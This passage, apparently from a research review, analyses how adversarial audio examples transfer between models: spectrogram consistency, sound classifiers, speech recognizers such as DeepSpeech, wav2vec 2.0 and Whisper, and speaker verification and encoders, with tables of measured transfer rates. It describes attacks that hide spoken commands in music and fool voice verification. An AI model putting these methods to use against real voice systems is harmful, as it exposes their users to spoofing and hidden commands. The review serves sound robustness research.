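Changing a spectrogram directly can produce one that matches no waveform, because its windows overlap. If windows of 1,024 samples start every 512 samples, almost every sample falls in two of them. If an attack changes the spectrum of one window but not that of its neighbour, the two spectra imply different values for the samples they share, so no waveform can produce both. Researchers call a spectrogram consistent if some waveform produces it.

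Most possible spectrograms are inconsistent, meaning that no waveform produces them. *Consistent ICA* (2020) explains that the consistent ones occupy only as many dimensions as the signal has samples. One second of audio at 32 kHz has 32,000 samples, but its complex spectrogram contains about 62,000 real numbers, so roughly half of the independent directions in which an attack could alter the spectrogram match no change in any waveform. If a new window starts every 128 samples, the spectrogram has about 249,000 numbers, and the share rises to 87%. A generated spectrogram can look correct and still be far from that of any real signal, according to *Adversarial Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (2019).

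Converting an inconsistent spectrogram to sound and back produces a different, consistent spectrogram. *Differentiable Consistency Constraints for Improved Deep Speech Enhancement* (2018) shows a substantial difference between the two spectrograms for a filtered speech recording. The conversion therefore removes part of an attack's perturbation, and the rest may no longer fool even the surrogate.

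If the spectrogram holds only magnitudes, the attacker also needs phases to produce a waveform. The attacker can reuse the original recording's phases or estimate new ones with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which converts repeatedly between spectrogram and waveform, as *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Speech-to-Speech Conversion with Time-Frequency Consistency* (2020) describes. With log-mel spectrograms, one second of cello audio has only about 3,900 values, fewer than its waveform has samples. A waveform that matches the spectrogram exactly may therefore exist, but it is hard to find because the mel bands merge neighbouring frequencies.

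### Five sound classifiers, attacked twice

In 2019 and again in 2020, Subramanian and colleagues measured transfer between the same five architectures. The models classify sounds from FSDKaggle2018, a collection with 41 labels. Four take log-mel spectrograms:

- VGG13, a plain convolutional network
- CRNN, which adds a recurrent layer that processes the sound in sequence
- GCNN, whose convolutions contain gates that control what passes through
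- dense-mel, in which layers pass their inputs on along with their outputs

The fifth, dense-wav, is the dense network with raw audio as its input.

In the 2019 experiment, Subramanian and colleagues used two untargeted attacks that look for very small perturbations. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the model as linear and steps toward the nearest decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the perturbation's size combined with a score for how far the model is from misclassifying the sound. The average SNR was between 42 and 56 dB, depending on the attack and the model. At 50 dB, the sound's amplitude is about 316 times the perturbation's. Transfer rates between pairs of models ranged from 0 to 9.96%.

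A year later, Subramanian and colleagues made targeted Carlini–Wagner examples on VGG13, choosing a wrong label at random for each clip. They stopped each attack when the probability of that label rose above 95%, when the SNR fell below 20 dB, or after 5,000 steps. The attack succeeded on 1,479 of 1,600 clips. The table compares the two experiments for examples made on VGG13.

| Target | Input | Transfer in 2019, at about 52 dB | Transfer in 2020, at about 29 dB | Target gave the chosen label, 2020 |
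|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | log-mel | 5.89% | 41.4% | 23.64% |
| GCNN | log-mel | 6.30% | 43.9% | 30.6% |
| dense-mel | log-mel | 0.20% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| dense-wav | waveform | 0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

The 2020 perturbations had about fourteen times the amplitude of the 2019 ones and went further past VGG13's decision boundary. In 2019, VGG13 gave the new label an average probability of 22% under DeepFool and 59% under Carlini–Wagner, whereas the 2020 attack could continue until that probability reached 95%. Both changes should help transfer, based on Tramèr and colleagues' boundary measurements on digits, but the experiments can't separate their effects because the attack's goal and stopping rule changed at the same time. A change in counting explains only a small part of the increase in transfer. The 2019 percentages all correspond to whole numbers of examples out of 492, two for each of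 246 clips, while the 2020 figures leave out clips that the target had already misclassified before the attack.

In the 2020 experiment, the perturbation's loudness made little difference to transfer. Examples that fooled CRNN had an average SNR of 28.3 dB, and those that didn't had 29.7 dB, with a standard deviation of around 6 dB in both groups. But the attack set the amount of noise for each clip, and clips that needed more noise may also have been harder to make the target misclassify. A fairer test would scale the same perturbation up and down.

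### How much of the barrier is the input?

Subramanian and colleagues inferred from the 2019 results that similar input representations help transfer, since examples made on VGG13, CRNN and GCNN never fooled dense-wav. They also inferred that a similar architecture helps, because one of the 492 examples made on dense-mel (0.20%) did fool it.

In the opposite direction, examples made on dense-wav fooled VGG13, CRNN and GCNN in 2.03% to 3.05% of cases. Examples made on dense-mel fooled them in only 0.81% to 1.63%, even though dense-mel takes log-mel spectrograms as those three do. Loudness is a likely reason, since the perturbations for dense-wav were louder, with average SNRs of 42 and 46 dB, compared with more than 55 dB for dense-mel.

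In 2020 they concluded that transfer almost disappears when the input, or even the settings used to compute it, differs between models. The dense models have different inputs from VGG13. Dense-mel starts a new window every 128 samples instead of every 512, so its spectrogram has four times as many columns. But both dense models also have a different architecture, average their output over eight separate heads, and are more accurate. In the 2019 measurements, the dense models gave the correct label an average probability of about 95% on clean clips, compared with 69% to 74% for the other three models, and confident predictions are harder to overturn whatever the input.

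The fairest comparison is between the two dense models, which differ in little besides their input. The transfer rate was 8.9% with log-mel input and 4.5% with raw audio. The much larger drop, from over 40% to 8.9%, occurred among models that all take log-mel spectrograms. So raw audio may have halved an already low rate, but it can't account for most of the overall drop.

The perturbations were weaker against the dense models than against VGG13, and they apparently no longer steered errors toward the intended label. When the perturbed clips fooled CRNN, 57% of the errors matched the label that the attack had chosen for VGG13. On dense-mel, matches made up 0.2% of the eligible clips, or about three clips, which is what errors spread evenly over the 40 wrong labels would give. A comparison with random noise at 29 dB would show whether the 4.5% on dense-wav depended on using a surrogate.

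### Normalization, distillation and labels

Some differences in preprocessing have little effect on transfer. The original VGG13 receives spectrograms rescaled by the mean and standard deviation of the training data. When Subramanian and colleagues trained it without this step, the adversarial examples made with it fooled CRNN in 38.9% of cases and GCNN in 41.9%, each within three percentage points of the earlier figure. This makes sense because rescaling changes the units of the input but discards no information.

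The researchers also tried to bring the surrogate closer to a target through distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. Adversarial examples made on a VGG13 distilled from dense-mel fooled dense-mel in 12.2% of cases, up from 8.9% with the original VGG13, and dense-wav in 6.1%, up from 4.5%. Examples made on a VGG13 distilled from CRNN fooled CRNN in 41.4% of cases, the same as before. With either distilled surrogate, the share of clips that CRNN assigned to the attack's chosen label fell from 23.64% to 9.2%. Distillation may not have caused that fall, because the original VGG13 was trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training clips, and the distilled surrogates were not.

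Transfer rates vary widely between sounds. The highest were 88% on CRNN (fireworks), 80% on GCNN (electric piano), 40.62% on dense-mel (electric piano) and 20% on dense-wav (cello). These are the extremes of 41 labels with about 30 clips each, so luck accounts for some of the spread. For example, distillation from dense-mel raised the rate for electric piano to 43.75%, which would be 14 clips out of 32 instead of 13. The increase for flute, from 33.96% to 56.60%, is harder to attribute to luck, and flute also became one of the three most transferable labels on CRNN and GCNN. Subramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit features specific to certain labels.

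### Rebuilding audio from an attacked spectrogram

In an experiment on music, attacks transferred far more strongly from a spectrogram model to a waveform model. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, trained one convolutional network on spectrograms and another on waveforms to recognize ten genres. They altered the magnitudes of the Fourier spectrogram with a one-step or an iterative attack, rebuilt the audio with the original phases, and gave it to the waveform model.

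| Audio given to the waveform model | Accuracy | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| original | 77.99% | – |
| rebuilt from the unaltered spectrogram | 78.29% | above 90 dB |
| rebuilt after the one-step attack | 27.91% | 14.6 dB |
| rebuilt after the iterative attack | 33.35% | 20.2 dB |

Reconstruction alone caused none of the 50-point fall, but this control used unaltered spectrograms, which are consistent and so convert back to sound almost perfectly. An altered spectrogram is generally inconsistent, and converting it reshapes the perturbation in ways that the control doesn't capture. Koerich and colleagues also didn't test random changes of the same loudness. Ordinary noise at an SNR of 15 dB might well account for some of the fall in a genre classifier, and their four listeners did notice the difference, mostly as a small background noise.

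The iterative attack reduced the spectrogram model's accuracy to 9.89%, compared with 16.76% for the one-step attack, but it did less damage to the waveform model. Dong and colleagues found the same reversal with images and attributed it to overfitting to the surrogate. Here, the one-step perturbation was also more than 5 dB louder, which may be enough to explain the reversal.

Two differences could explain why this result differs from the 4.5% on dense-wav. Relative to the sound, the one-step perturbations of Koerich and colleagues had about five times the amplitude of those made on VGG13. Also, although their waveform model takes raw audio, its first layer is a fixed bank of gammatone filters that splits the sound into frequency bands, which produces something similar to a spectrogram.

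Koerich and colleagues didn't test the waveform model on audio rebuilt from mel spectrograms, because the Griffin-Lim algorithm made even the unaltered music noisy. The rebuilt clips had an average SNR of 8.7 dB relative to the originals. The attack's perturbation was much smaller, with an SNR of about 43 dB relative to the rebuilt clip, so the reconstruction error would have masked it.

*Cross-representation transferable adversarial examples generation for audio classification* (2025) reports that examples made on a waveform surrogate failed against mel-spectrogram models. Tian and colleagues also describe transfer between the two kinds of model as a persistent obstacle, and they attack both kinds of surrogate together to overcome it. One cause may be that mel-spectrograms discard the perturbation's changes to phase. The perturbations may also be fragile. Esmaeilpour and colleagues found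 that multiplying an adversarial waveform by a small random factor restored the correct label, and a perturbation that a change of volume can undo is unlikely to survive a change of representation.

### Changing the features alone

Research on speaker verification comes closer to isolating the effect of the input representation. A verification system decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. In *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) trained the same network design on the same speech collection, once with mel spectrograms and once with MFCCs. They attacked the mel version, rebuilt the audio and tested it on the MFCC version.

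The MFCC model's accuracy was 87.5% on the original recordings, 81% on reconstructed speech without the attack, and 62.25% on the adversarial speech. Reconstruction alone lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, so the attack accounts for only the further 18.75. The share of impostors the model accepted rose from 16% to 46%. A direct attack on the MFCCs lowered accuracy by 61.75 points, so about 30% of the damage transferred. Rebuilding the audio, which the direct attack didn't require, may explain some of the difference.

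Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems*, compared how changing the features and changing the model affected transfer. Both surrogates were i-vector systems, which use an older statistical method to summarize a voice as a list of numbers. One surrogate used log power spectra, which are squared Fourier magnitudes on a log scale, without mel bands, and the other used MFCCs. One target was an i-vector system, and the other was an x-vector system, which does the same job with a neural network. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors.

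| What differs between surrogate and target | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| features | 7.20% | 13.82% | 50.02% | 69.04% |
| model | 6.62% | 14.06% | 57.43% | 74.32% |
| features and model | 6.62% | 9.49% | 25.47% | 37.51% |

The attack stayed strong at the higher perturbation budgets when the target differed from the surrogate in either its features or its model, but weakened considerably when it differed in both. At ε = 1, where listeners couldn't tell the log-spectrum examples from the originals, a direct attack pushed the error rate above 97%, but even a single difference removed most of the effect.

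The first two rows aren't directly comparable, however, because ε limits the change to each feature value, and a change of 5 in a log spectrum may not be as loud as a change of 5 in an MFCC. Li and colleagues also passed the altered MFCCs straight to the x-vector system, but had to convert the altered log spectra to audio first. The attack in which only the model differed between surrogate and target therefore skipped a step that may have weakened the other two.

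Studies of synthetic speech detectors disagree about why adversarial examples fail to transfer between some models. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) attributes the failures to the input features, because two of its detectors, LCNN and SpecRNet, take cepstral coefficients with evenly spaced frequency bands (LFCCs), and two others take raw waveforms. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) found that attacks transferred well between LCNN and SpecRNet, while the waveform detector RawNet3 was a poor surrogate and a hard target. The paper first considers the shared features as a possible explanation, but attributes the good transfer to the similar sizes of the two networks after attacks with MFCCs gave comparable results. Neither paper compares coefficients with waveforms on the same architecture.

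### Which representation transfers most within itself

Transfer between models that share a representation may also depend on which representation they share. Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022) trained three image-recognition architectures, ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, on MFCC, Fourier and wavelet pictures of everyday sounds. They then measured transfer between architectures trained on the same representation. Each cell below gives the average over the six surrogate-target pairs, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

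| Sound collection | MFCC | Fourier | Wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-10 (10 labels) | 57% (48–69%) | 60% (52–71%) | 70% (63–77%) |
| ESC-50 (50 labels) | 56% (52–64%) | 59% (55–66%) | 66% (51–76%) |
| UrbanSound8k (10 labels) | 60% (50–68%) | 67% (56–74%) | 71% (68–72%) |

The averages have the same order in all three collections. Esmaeilpour and colleagues suggest that Fourier pictures transfer more than MFCCs because they contain more information, and they recommend MFCCs to anyone who wants to limit transfer. But on UrbanSound8k, the best ResNet-18 with MFCC input was only 71% accurate, compared with 92% for Fourier and 95% for wavelets.

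The ranking of representations also varies between pairs of models. In one of the two directions between GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, MFCC examples transferred better than Fourier examples in all three datasets. The attacks also changed the values of the images, so equal budgets may not produce equally loud perturbations. Esmaeilpour and colleagues treat a spectrogram and its waveform as freely convertible into each other. This is true of a complete complex spectrogram but not of MFCCs, which discard phase and fine spectral detail. The ranking may therefore change when the perturbations have to be converted into sound.

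Earlier results from the same team don't show a consistent wavelet effect. In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2019), they tested a linear support vector machine on one-step adversarial examples made for convolutional networks. The support vector machine's error rate was about three percentage points higher on ESC-10 with wavelet input than with a blend of Fourier, MFCC and other visual representations, but about three points lower on the other two datasets.

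## Why single labels transfer more easily than transcripts

The classifiers compared so far give each clip a single label. A speech recognizer produces a transcript, often from similar inputs, and for years targeted attacks hardly ever transferred between recognizers. Comparing the two tasks helps explain what makes a classifier vulnerable to attacks made on other models.

Many recognizers cut the recording into short overlapping frames, compute features such as MFCCs for each frame, and use a neural network to assign a character to every frame. A final step merges repeated characters, so "ccaaatt" becomes "cat".

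An untargeted attack on a speech recognizer only has to make the transcript wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce a transcript chosen in advance. Researchers usually measure the damage from an untargeted attack by the word error rate. Suppose the speaker says "open the door", the attacker wants "call my brother", and the recognizer outputs "hope in a drawer". The word error rate is 133%, because all three words are wrong and there is one extra, but the targeted attack has failed completely because none of the attacker's words appear.

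### Identically trained recognizers

The evidence against targeted transfer came from *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, a survey by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020). They wrote to the researchers behind the attacks they reviewed, and for ten of the 18 attacks they were told that nobody had tested transfer and that it would probably fail. They also made more than 17,000 adversarial examples on one version of the recognizer DeepSpeech, and these failed on nine others, according to *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

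In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tried to find which parts of a recognizer prevent transfer. They started with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they removed or changed, so they built recognizers small enough for some attacks to transfer.

Researchers trained five models with the same architecture, settings, data and random seed to transcribe one-second recordings of the digits one to nine. Each model had only about 250,000 weights. The five still differed slightly, probably because training on parallel hardware is rarely exactly repeatable. Their average accuracy was 95%, and they agreed with each other 92% of the time.

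For clips that all five transcribed correctly, the attack tried to turn each digit into every other digit by minimizing

‖δ‖² + L(f(x + δ), t)

where t is the chosen digit. It ran for 500 steps, and the researchers saved a version every 50 steps, making sure that the surrogate's confidence in the chosen digit was above 0.99. This gave 4,050 targeted examples, although ten versions could come from the same run, so the number of separate attacks was probably closer to 400. They tested each example on the other four recognizers and counted a success only if the target output the chosen digit. They then changed one part of the design at a time, trained five new models and repeated the attack.

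| Design | Accuracy | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| control | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| pictures of digits instead of sound | 93% | 92% | 19% |
| trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 95% | 94% | 60% |
| convolutional layer instead of recurrent layer | 94% | 91% | 88% |
| one label per clip instead of a character per frame | – | – | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 92% | 87% | 19% |
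| sequences of four digits | 95% | 86% | 4% |

Output type affected transfer the most. To change a transcript from "nine" to "two", a perturbation has to produce the right characters in the right order, and if the target model decodes even one of them differently, the transcript is wrong. When the model gives one label per clip, the perturbation only has to raise one score above eight others, and changes anywhere in the clip can contribute.

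Longer transcripts transfer less often because every word has to transfer. If each word transferred independently 42% of the time, a four-word sequence would transfer 0.42⁴, or 3.1%, of the time, which is close to the 4% measured. At the same rate, a 15-word sentence, the average length in English according to Abdullah and colleagues, would transfer about twice in a million attempts.

A larger vocabulary makes it harder for an attacker to make the target model output a chosen word. With 30 words there are 29 wrong answers instead of eight, so a perturbation that causes an error is less likely to produce the word the attacker wants. This matters mainly for targeted attacks, since an untargeted attack accepts any of the 29. The models' agreement on clean clips also dropped by five points, but Abdullah and colleagues doubt that this could explain most of the fall in transfer.

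A recurrent layer carries information forward from frame to frame, so its response to a perturbation depends on everything earlier in the clip. Small differences between two trained models could therefore build up over time. They would have less opportunity to do so in a convolutional layer, which combines only neighbouring frames. The experiment didn't test that mechanism, and removing the recurrent layer isn't enough to make adversarial examples transfer in large recognizers. Abdullah and colleagues trained several recognizers without recurrent layers on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of read English, and none of the adversarial examples transferred.

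The effect of MFCCs is harder to interpret. The surrogate and target both used them, so their representations matched. Abdullah and colleagues think MFCCs smooth the features and therefore the decision boundaries. Without MFCCs, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, a sign of overfitting to the surrogate, while with MFCCs it stayed level. But smoother surrogates produced more transferable attacks in the image experiments, so for this explanation to hold, smoothing the target would have to reduce transfer more than smoothing the surrogate increases it.

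The result for pictures is weak evidence about images in general, because the researchers unrolled each picture into a list of 16,384 numbers and fed it through a speech pipeline that included MFCCs. When they attacked an ordinary convolutional digit classifier with about the same number of weights, every example transferred.

The attack also penalized large perturbations without setting a hard limit, so their loudness could vary from one design to another. If the recurrent models needed less noise to reach 0.99 confidence, for example, quieter perturbations would explain part of their lower transfer rate.

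An ordinary sound classifier is most like the version with one label per clip, but 99% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. When Subramanian and colleagues made examples on VGG13 and tested them on models with other architectures, the examples produced the chosen label, one of 41, at most 31% of the time.

### The case for robust features

Chen and colleagues argue that targeted attacks can transfer between large recognizers. They think the robustness of the adversarial features matters more than the similarity of the models, and that earlier attacks failed because their features were too specific to DeepSpeech.

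To test this, they attacked DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with the same gradient method as the earlier study, but added random noise during the attack and restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. They did this to keep only features that survive disturbance. They hid ten spoken commands in two-second clips of songs, and five transferred to at least one other recognizer.

A recognizer's similarity to the surrogate did not reliably predict whether the examples would fool it. Of 92 examples of "turn off the light" that worked on the surrogate, none worked on either of two later versions of DeepSpeech, but 87 worked on a commercially hosted recognizer. For "where is my car", 140 of 141 examples worked on each later version, and 120 worked on the hosted recognizer.

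The large counts overstate the evidence. Chen and colleagues saved up to 150 versions from each attack, so the 92 examples are variations on one perturbation, and five commands out of ten is the more informative result. They also counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or the hosted service's top five. The perturbations were loud, with SNRs between about 4 and 12 dB.

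Clip length also seemed to matter. Two-second clips gave the best attacks, and the characters in "weather" were timed more like synthetic speech in one- and two-second clips than in four-second clips. This suggests that the perturbations transferred partly because they contained something like an ordinary pronunciation of the phrase.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues list CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music, as transferable. A loud perturbation that contains the cues of real speech can evidently make another recognizer transcribe a chosen phrase. Whether a quiet perturbation can do the same depends on how the recognizers are trained.

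### Transfer between self-supervised recognizers

A self-supervised encoder such as wav2vec 2.0 first learns from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden parts of the recording. Developers then add an output layer and fine-tune the network on transcribed speech. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) compared transfer between recognizers with and without this pretraining. They measured both untargeted and targeted attacks by word error rate. For the untargeted attack, they calculated it against what the speaker said, so a higher rate means a stronger attack. For the targeted attack, they calculated it against the chosen transcript, so a lower rate means a stronger attack.

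| Surrogate | Target | Error against the speaker's words | Error against the chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| recurrent encoder | the same encoder with an added decoder | 121% | 86% |
| recurrent encoder | transformer with decoder | 34% | 108% |
| transformer encoder | recurrent encoder with decoder | 14% | 96% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours of transcribed speech | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
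| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

The two measures differ widely for the first pair. Sharing an encoder was enough for the attack to ruin the target's transcript, but not to make the target produce the chosen one. Between the two wav2vec 2.0 base models, about half of the chosen transcript transferred. These models started from the same pretrained weights, like the fine-tuned recognizers of Nafez and colleagues, so some transfer is expected. The large and base models have different architectures and starting weights, yet the attack on the large one transferred about 37% of the chosen words. To Olivier and Raj's knowledge, this was the first targeted attack to transfer between speech recognizers.

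A follow-up, *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), made adversarial versions of 85 recorded sentences, each meant to be transcribed as an unrelated sentence of similar length. The attack ran for 10,000 steps on the summed losses of two surrogates, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. A third model, Data2Vec Base, helped select the best version, so it doesn't count as a held-out target. The perturbations were far quieter than those of Chen and colleagues, with an average SNR of 30 dB.

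| Held-out recognizers | Number | Chosen words produced | Spoken words lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-supervised, pretrained on the surrogates' kind of speech | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| self-supervised, pretrained wholly or partly on other speech | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| no self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The middle column is one minus the word error rate against the chosen transcript, or zero if that would be negative. It measures how much of each transcript the attack produced, not how many sentences came out complete. Some of the recognizers used a language model to correct unlikely word sequences, which helped the attacker because the chosen transcripts were real English sentences. Without the language model, the highest figure falls from 81% to 64%.

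A louder perturbation didn't close the gap between recognizers with and without pretraining. At 22 dB, the targeted success rate rose by a median of ten percentage points on the recognizers with self-supervised pretraining, but fell on all four without pretraining.

### How much is due to pretraining?

Those groups of recognizers differ in several ways, so Olivier and colleagues also compared wav2vec 2.0 models with and without pretraining, using one surrogate at a time. They measured the share of correct characters instead of words. Two random English sentences match on 15% to 20% of characters, so only scores above about 20% indicate a partly successful attack.

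The score was 25% to 47% between models that were pretrained differently and each fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech. It was 7% to 11% when only the surrogate was pretrained, and 2% to 3% when only the target was. Two models trained from scratch scored 19% and 23% against each other, hardly more than chance.

The models trained from scratch were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9% and 11% on clean speech, compared with 2% to 3% for most of the pretrained ones. To check whether this mattered, the researchers attacked pretrained models that they had fine-tuned on very little transcribed speech, which had clean error rates of 11% and 25%. Attacks from the larger models still fooled these easily, with scores of 37% to 43%, so low accuracy doesn't explain why the models trained from scratch resisted attacks.

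The control is less convincing for surrogates. The pretrained model with an 11% error rate scored only 13% and 6% against the two large pretrained models, so low accuracy could partly explain why the surrogates trained from scratch performed poorly. The paper calls self-supervised learning the main cause of transfer, but a shorter version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2023), calls it "a major cause", which fits the evidence better.

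HuBERT Large was the best single surrogate. Adversarial examples made on it caused six other self-supervised models fine-tuned on the same transcripts to output between 14% and 55% of the attacker's chosen words. The examples produced none of those words on a model pretrained on another speech collection or on the models trained from scratch.

The attack also used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the surrogate at each step. In the example Olivier and colleagues plotted, the attack without dropout fooled the surrogate faster but lost its effect on the other models. This again looks like overfitting to the surrogate. However, attacks that used dropout still failed to transfer between models trained from scratch.

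### Precise targets and shared features

Olivier and colleagues attribute the need for pretraining to how precise the target output is. An attack on a ten-class image classifier has only ten possible target labels, while there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words. They argue that a more precise target output relies on more of the surrogate's features, so the target model has to share more of them for the attack to transfer.

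To test the link between transfer and the precision of the target, they attacked a classifier of small photographs and specified its top k labels in order, instead of only the first. As k increased, the attack still worked on the surrogate more than 95% of the time, but transfer fell from above 30% at k = 1 to nearly 10%, the level of chance.

They also tried an easier target on speech, adding only the word "But" at the start of the correct transcript. They trained five small recognizers with different random seeds and no self-supervised pretraining. At an SNR of at least 30 dB, the attack transferred between them in 18% of cases on average. In the earlier tests on DeepSpeech, full transcripts had a word-level rate of 0%. The recognizers differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that even models without pretraining share enough features for a one-word change to transfer.

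Olivier and colleagues build on the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues to explain why pretraining adds to the overlap between the features that different models learn. Speech is redundant, so a recognizer can transcribe it using only some of the available cues, and two recognizers may learn different ones. Pretraining a model to predict hidden parts of the sound requires it to learn a fuller description of the sound, which should make separately pretrained models more alike. Olivier and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they found no practical way to measure the overlap directly.

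The overlap between models may also come from similar pretraining data. All six recognizers that produced at least half of the chosen words had been trained on the same kind of recordings as the surrogates, of people reading aloud, and the two trained on other data produced far fewer. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of similar training data. In either case, a single label needs less overlap, which is why ordinary sound classifiers can be vulnerable to targeted transfer without shared pretraining.

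### Recent attacks from a single recognizer

Newer recognizers differ from both DeepSpeech and wav2vec 2.0. Whisper, for example, pairs an encoder with a text-generating decoder and was trained on roughly 680,000 hours of loosely labelled speech. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, caution that weaknesses in one generation of recognizers do not necessarily carry over to the next. Two recent studies found considerable transfer to or from Whisper, but both measured only untargeted success.

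In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) attacked DeepSpeech2 with three existing methods, adding a second goal to each. The added goal was to bring the perturbed speech's internal representation in WavLM, a self-supervised encoder, closer to that of a recording of the chosen sentence. DeepSpeech2 was the only surrogate for transcription, but the attack also used gradients from WavLM.

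A transfer counted as successful if more than half of the characters in the transcript were wrong. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the extra goal raised the success rate on Whisper-large-v3 from 29.5% to 60%, and the word error rate from 51% to 77%. The SNR was 8.8 dB in both cases, so extra noise doesn't explain the gain. With another attack, the success rate rose from 10.5% to 42%, but the SNR also fell from 15 to 13.1 dB. All of these perturbations were loud, and without a random-noise baseline it is unclear how many of the errors came from attacking the surrogate rather than from the noise itself.

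WavLM's early layers, which represent basic acoustic patterns, helped more than its later ones. Jin and colleagues had expected the opposite, because later layers capture more of the language. The result fits the idea that recognizers differ less in how they represent sound than in how they turn it into text.

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), Liao, Zhang and colleagues converted each recording into WavLM features and changed those instead of adding noise to the waveform. They changed the features by at most 10% of their total length, then turned them back into speech with a vocoder, a network that generates sound from features. They attacked only Whisper-small, choosing the changes that made the correct transcript least likely. The table gives the word error rate on undefended English recognizers.

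| Recognizer | Role | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | surrogate | 75.4% |
| Whisper-large | held-out target | 53.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | held-out target | 42.1% |
| HuBERT | held-out target | 39.8% |

Rebuilding the speech probably doesn't cause most of these errors. When Liao and colleagues removed the goal of fooling the recognizer and kept the rest of the method, the word error rate was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for Whisper-small on the original recordings. Ten listeners judged the altered speech indistinguishable from the original in 86% of pairs, and human transcripts of the altered speech had a word error rate of 5.5%.

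The attacks that changed the waveform directly mostly transferred poorly from Whisper-small to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Changing WavLM features may have transferred better because WavLM, like both targets, was trained by self-supervision and may share with them the features that the attack altered. Using an encoder unrelated to the targets would be a better test.

A word error rate of 40% or 50% does not show that an attacker could choose the recognizer's transcript. Liao and colleagues did not set a target transcript. Jin and colleagues did, but they measured only the errors relative to the original transcript and left the transfer of targeted attacks to future work.

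## Transfer across architectures, tasks and training data

As with speech recognizers, training method is hard to separate from training data in other audio tasks, because surrogates and targets tend to differ in several ways at once. Papers also use "across datasets" to describe largely unrelated results.

### Three meanings of "across datasets"

"Transfer across training data" sometimes means that researchers repeated an experiment on several datasets. Esmaeilpour and colleagues measured transfer on three collections of everyday sounds, but within each collection, the surrogate and the target learned from the same recordings. The repetition shows that the result doesn't depend on one collection, but not that an attacker with different recordings would succeed.

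In other papers, the surrogate and the target learned from different data, as they would in most attacks by outsiders. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on images by splitting a training set in half. They found that adversarial examples transferred much less well between models trained on different halves than between models trained on the same half.

The phrase can also refer to the sounds that the attacker perturbs. A universal perturbation is one fixed piece of noise that fools a classifier when added to many recordings, including ones the attacker did not use to compute it. It may work only on the model the attacker computed it on, in which case it has not transferred between models.

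Xie and colleagues use "cross-dataset" in a sense close to this last one. They trained a generator, a network that outputs perturbations, on one speech collection and used it on recordings from another, attacking the same recognizer throughout. In one set of tests, generators trained on matching and non-matching speech had attack success rates within one percentage point of each other, so the perturbations evidently depended little on the generator's training speech. These tests did not measure whether the perturbations would fool a recognizer trained on different speech.

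Few audio studies train the surrogate and the target on different data. Among those discussed here, only *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), Kreuk and colleagues, and Nafez and colleagues clearly do. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) tests one perturbation on many sounds. Most of the others change the model but not the training data.

### Speaker encoders of different designs

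A speaker encoder turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two recordings of the same person and different for two people. Nakamura, Takahashi and Nakashika (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Speaker Embedding Models for Voice Privacy Protection*, tested whether perturbations could hide a speaker's identity from encoders they were not made for. They compared four encoders:

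- x-vector, a fairly simple network from 2018
- ECAPA-TDNN, a later network that adds attention, which gives more weight to the most informative parts of the recording
- TitaNet, a convolutional network that also uses attention
- MelStyleEncoder, part of a speech synthesizer, where it captures a person's speaking style

All the identification models learned to recognise the same 146 speakers from LibriTTS, a collection of English read aloud. The attack changed each waveform sample by at most 0.001 and pushed the perturbed recording's embedding away from the original's. The table gives the share of 100 recordings that each model attributed to the right speaker after 100 attack steps. Figures in brackets are for the surrogate itself. TitaNet served only as a target.

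| Surrogate | x-vector | ECAPA-TDNN | MelStyleEncoder | TitaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 98% | 99% | 76% | 99% |
| x-vector | (5%) | 32% | 53% | 51% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 75% | (14%) | 57% | 97% |
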